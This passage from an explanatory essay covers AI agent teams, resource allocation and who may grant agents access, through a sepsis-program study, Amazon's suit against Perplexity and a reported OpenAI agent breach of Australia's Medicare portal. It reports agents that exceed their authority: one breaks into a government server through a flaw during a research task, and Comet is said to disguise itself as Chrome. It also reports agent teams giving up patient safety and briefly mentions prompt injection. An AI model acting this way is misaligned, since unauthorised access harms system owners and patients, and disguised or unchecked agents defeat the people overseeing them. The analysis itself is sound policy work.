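In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

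(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Keeping to $1,000 would have meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases. The agents had to choose between keeping to that limit and catching more cases, and the teams gave up much more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two.

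Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The manager gave each coder one part of the program. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The language model that labelled the behaviours was first given each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

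Giving agents a group chat didn't consistently improve the teams' results, and neither did having them review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Combining this with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work was best. With both, the teams' results on the sepsis task returned to the single agent's range on every model.

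The second task was to build a news recommender that had to choose between popularity and accuracy. The same combination was the most reliable remedy, but one model's teams stayed eight points below the single agent. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap on this task than on the sepsis task. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at three points. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

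These results complicate the principle of least privilege. If an owner followed it strictly, each coder could change only its own part of the program, and none could repair a fault that arises between parts. In the experiment, the coders could already change files in a shared workspace, but they had no clear responsibility to use that access. A team with narrower permissions would need a safety lead responsible for the whole program, with enough access to act. That access would also make the safety lead the most valuable target for an attacker.

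### Central allocation or rules for each agent

A rule that agents follow on their own works best when each agent has the information to apply it. A car can stop for a flashing light without asking anyone, and a shopping agent can read its messages before it orders. But ranking 92 jobs against one budget requires someone to compare the requests, because the value of funding a job depends on what everyone else needs. A coordinator or a lead can do this, or a manager can publish an order of priority. In the release queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the manager's priorities did about as well without a lead as with one.

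Local rules can also make agents too cautious. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups left part of a shared resource unused even when they had evidence that more was available. An allocator with an accurate record could have released the unused part.

Central allocation creates a single point of failure. An allocator that works 99.9% of the time is out of action for about 43 minutes a month. If the agents stop whenever it fails, all their work stops together, and if they carry on without it, the account can be overdrawn again. Waiting 43 minutes is tolerable for office purchases but not for drones in flight, which is a good reason to settle drones' routes before take-off. If the service then fails, new flights have to wait, but those already in the air have their reserved airspace.

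The firm with $100 could likewise reserve $20 for each agent in advance and keep the other $60 under central control. During an outage, each agent could spend only its $20, so the two together couldn't overdraw the account. An $80 purchase would have to wait until the allocator was working again.

A coordinator can also be wrong or deceived. If it is a language model that reads everyone's requests, a hostile instruction in one user's message or a single misjudged priority could affect what all the others get. If ordinary software still checks that R + x ≤ M, a deceived model can still favour the wrong agent, but it can't spend more than the firm has.

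## Who is entitled to grant an agent access

Anyone who relies on spending limits, tokens or reservations to control an agent's access assumes that whoever granted the access had the right to do so. Several parties may claim that right at once. A customer may want an agent to shop in a store that doesn't admit agents, an employee may connect one to the firm's files, and a city may object to driverless cars that the state has licensed.

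### Four claims to decide

The argument for letting users grant access is that the account, the money and the errand are theirs. Someone buying batteries online can ask a friend to order them, or let a password manager fill in the form, without being expected to ask the shop. If a shop could refuse every agent except its own, it could also make it harder for customers to compare prices. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, makes a related argument for journalists and researchers who study online platforms with automated tools that volunteers let into their accounts.

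An employer can reply that its staff's access belongs to the firm, so they need its permission to pass that access on to an agent. A purchasing manager may be allowed to read customers' contracts, but an agent that runs on another company's servers would share the data with that company, which the firm may have promised its customers not to do. The firm also pays for the agent's mistakes.

The owner of a service runs the computers and has to protect all its other customers. It can notice an attack spread across a thousand accounts, which no single account holder would see. A public authority acts for people who had no say in granting the access, such as pedestrians who never agreed to share a street with a driverless car.

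| Who claims the right | What they can grant | What their "yes" doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| User | Use of their own account, money and data | Whether the service accepts agents |
| Employer | Use of the firm's accounts and files | Whether customers agreed to share their data |
| Service owner | Entry to its systems | Whether the user wants this particular purchase |
| Public authority | Use of roads and airspace | Whether a private owner consents |

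The most cautious rule would let an agent do only what all four allow. If U, E, S and L are the sets of actions that the user, the employer, the service owner and the law allow, the agent may then do only what lies in

U ∩ E ∩ S ∩ L.

When several parties can each refuse an agent access, the party that refuses most has the most power. It is also unclear what each party should be entitled to refuse. A store can clearly keep a customer out of other people's accounts, but it is less clear whether the store can admit the customer and refuse the software the customer has chosen.

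### Amazon's store and Perplexity's shopping agent

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on a customer's behalf, but Perplexity's dispute with Amazon predates Comet. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon found in November 2024 that Perplexity was making purchases for its subscribers through Prime accounts it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop until the companies reached terms, but in August 2025 Amazon detected Perplexity's agents in the store again, this time through Comet.

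In an October letter, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued Perplexity in November.

Amazon argues that a customer's consent isn't enough, because the store belongs to Amazon. It has since said much the same about Muse, an assistant made by Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying they should operate openly and let each restaurant decide whether to take part.

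In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity argues that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users". It compares its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at the checkout. It also accuses Amazon of trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

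Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its demand to choose which ones to admit. If every agent looks like a person using Chrome, a store can't slow down one that is malfunctioning or trace a fraudulent order. But once an agent identifies itself, the store can also block it for commercial reasons. Agents' makers will therefore have little reason to identify them, even with good credentials available, unless stores have to admit agents that identify themselves honestly on reasonable terms.

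### What the courts have decided so far

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's agents out of Amazon's systems. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised the access, whatever its customers had agreed to (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

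Chesney relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their permission. The appeals court held that Power Ventures needed permission both from the members, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it. Under that approach, S stays in the formula above, so the customer's consent makes no difference if Amazon admits no outside agents.

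The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). A three-judge panel cancelled it on 4 August.

The panel's reasoning depends on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

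1. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser.
2. When the customer asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the assistant follows them in the customer's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges found this explained most clearly in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. They concluded that the customer was using the assistant to access Amazon's computers, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

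The judges were also concerned that, under Amazon's reading of the federal law, a shopper who sent an agent to the store might be guilty of helping to commit a crime. They applied the principle that courts should interpret an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused.

The decision leaves a lot open. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel's warning that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges were deciding only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a temporary order. They did not decide:

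- whether Perplexity is liable on other grounds, such as a civil wrong against Amazon
- whether an AI company with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the store
- whether anyone had *authorised* the access, since Amazon's claim had already failed on who was doing the accessing.

They did say that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relies on contract law. Constantin reports that in the complaint, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could show that those servers do contact its own,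 the panel's main reason for its ruling would no longer apply.

Amazon had also begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. The August ruling made it harder to use hacking law against an agent's maker, but it didn't oblige Amazon to admit any agent, so for now Amazon can refuse any agent it can recognise.

Customers may have gained a right that carries some risk. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that Amazon's conditions on agents apply to the customers who use them, not to companies like Perplexity. Amazon initially suspended some customers' accounts, then reversed that decision. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers themselves.

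### Asking whose errand the agent is running

The panel's reasoning may not last, because many agents no longer run on the customer's computer. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. If a customer gave two agents the same instruction, the law might treat one as the customer's tool and the other as a separate visitor, just because of where each one runs.

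Wu proposes that courts ask whom the agent is acting for. An agent that follows its user's instructions would normally inherit the user's right to enter an online store's website. It would lose that right if the agent's provider used the visit for the provider's own purposes, for example to collect prices for a database while the agent buys batteries for the user. The store would have to prove this, and could still close accounts, block traffic or sue for breach of contract.

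This is a better test than the location of the software, because it depends on what the agent does. But the store never sees what the user told the agent to do, so it would often have to sue to find out. Wu acknowledges this difficulty but thinks the store can learn enough from its own records and from documents disclosed in court.

The test also doesn't fit an agent that a stranger has taken over through prompt injection, because that agent serves neither the user nor the provider. Stores have good reason to worry about such agents, and Wu's presumption does little to help them until after the damage has occurred.

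Wu also mentions that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature shops on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. A rule that let any site claim hacking whenever it objected to an agent's access could therefore be used against Amazon too.

### A research task that reached a government server

The owner's claim is much stronger when the user has no account and the information isn't theirs. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament.

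Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal of another agency, Services Australia.

OpenAI told the agency by email that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or set up continuing access. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "no personal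 information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Three months passed before the news reached his office.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days at most | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days at least | OpenAI had documented it but not told Services Australia |
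| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia had the email, but the Prime Minister's office didn't know |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which may excuse part of the first delay. The second delay is harder to excuse, since OpenAI knew whose server it was. It then sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

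*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese publicly blamed OpenAI and said it had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed, and that the incident may have affected three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. Neither Albanese's criticism nor the government's response is a legal finding of liability.

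Services Australia was responsible for the flaw in its portal, but the flaw did not amount to permission for the agent to enter. The server accepted the agent's instructions because of the flaw, and nobody with authority over the server had agreed to them. Unlike in the Amazon case, there was no customer who could count as the real visitor. The agent was OpenAI's own, so it is hard to see who else could be responsible for what it did.

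### When an instruction implies permission

People leave most of the details out of their instructions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had read routine instructions as allowing more than anyone had meant.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with what an agent may do without explicit permission. Wu cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. It says an agent may do what is "necessary or incidental" to the aims of the principal, the person the agent acts for, as the agent *reasonably* understands those aims. A human assistant sent to post a parcel may therefore buy a stamp without asking, but may not buy a van.

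| Instruction | Probably implied | Not implied | Whose permission is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find out why this test fails" | Running the test | Pushing a fix | The developer's |
| "Order batteries from my usual shop" | Signing in and paying for one pack | Starting a monthly subscription | The customer's |
| "Research medical spending" | Reading published statistics | Sending commands to a server through a flaw | The portal owner's |

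An agent's chosen method can require an act that the principal's aim doesn't require, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of the report. Non-public files might have improved the research on medical spending, but "research" doesn't ordinarily include breaking into a server, and a human researcher would know that.

Even a clear instruction from OpenAI wouldn't have made the Medicare breach permissible, because OpenAI couldn't give its agent a right over the portal that it didn't have itself. Implied authority concerns only what the principal has agreed to. An agent therefore has to consider both whether its user would want an action and whether the user is entitled to allow it.

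Agency law transfers imperfectly to software. A human agent who exceeds their authority can lose a job or face a lawsuit, so they have good reason to ask when in doubt. The law doesn't treat a program as an agent. The *Restatement* describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so the responsibility stays with a person or company. Wu infers that the provider is the party that can exceed the user's authority, and that courts can apply the existing rules on scope and loyalty to the provider.

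The tests by Yang and colleagues suggested that AI agents are also poor judges of unstated limits. An agent can reasonably treat silence as permission for minor, reversible steps within the user's own account. When a step affects someone else's property, the agent should treat silence as a refusal, because the person who stayed silent usually wasn't entitled to agree.

### State permits and city streets

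With driverless cars, the question is also which level of government is entitled to grant access. In California, two state agencies, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission, issue the permits, and a city can't refuse to admit a company that has them.

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire and transport officials had objected, partly because the cars were getting in the way of fire crews. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise that October, but this only partly vindicates the city, since the suspension wasn't about fire crews and Waymo kept its permits.

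Cities argue that they run the streets, the buses and the fire engines, and that their residents bear the cost when a car blocks one. States answer that few cities have the engineers to judge a driving system, and that a car may cross several cities in one trip. Local vetoes also add up. If a route passed through ten cities and each had a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would agree is

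0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35%.

States differ in how much power they give cities over automated vehicles. Texas has barred its cities from regulating them since 2017, while New York City requires its own permit for testing. In August 2025 the city's transport department allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars, each with a specialist behind the wheel, but the company also needed the state's permission. New York's arrangement resembles the rule in the Power Ventures case, under which permission from one party is not enough.

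California has kept driverless car permits with the state but given local officials narrower powers, such as setting emergency geofences and, from 2028, suing when the cars block emergency crews. This division seems sensible because a car's ability to detect a cyclist doesn't depend on which city it is in, while only local officials are likely to know that there are fire hoses across a street.

### DJI replaces its locks with warnings

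A manufacturer can also control access, even if no law gives it the right. For years, the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used software to stop its drones from flying in sensitive places, such as around major airports. A pilot who had the FAA's permission to fly there also had to ask DJI to unlock the drone.

On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that it was removing the locks that kept its drones out of restricted areas in the United States, as it had in much of Europe the year before. Its app would use the FAA's map data and warn pilots when they approached a restricted area, but they could dismiss the warning and carry on. The restrictions and the penalties for breaking them didn't change. DJI argued that the law makes the pilot responsible for a flight, and that the FAA doesn't require manufacturers to build in such locks.

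The old system let a private company block flights that the public authority had approved, which could delay an emergency crew. The new one removes that obstacle for authorised pilots, but also makes it easier for careless pilots to enter restricted airspace. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that this could greatly affect safety because some pilots know little about airspace restrictions. Four days before the announcement, a drone had hit and grounded a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, although DJI said it had been planning the change for some time.

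California requires driverless cars to have their limits built in, the opposite of the choice made for consumer drones. One reason is that a consumer drone usually has a pilot who can read a warning, while a driverless car may carry nobody able to act on one. But evidence on permission requests suggests that people learn to click through warnings they see often, and a pilot who lives near an airport may see one on every flight.

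DJI could have kept its drones locked out of restricted areas and let the FAA decide who may enter. If the FAA issued its approvals as signed digital credentials, a drone could check one and unlock itself for the approved area and time, without the pilot asking DJI. This would require an up-to-date map and a credential that works without a phone signal, and somebody would have to pay for both.
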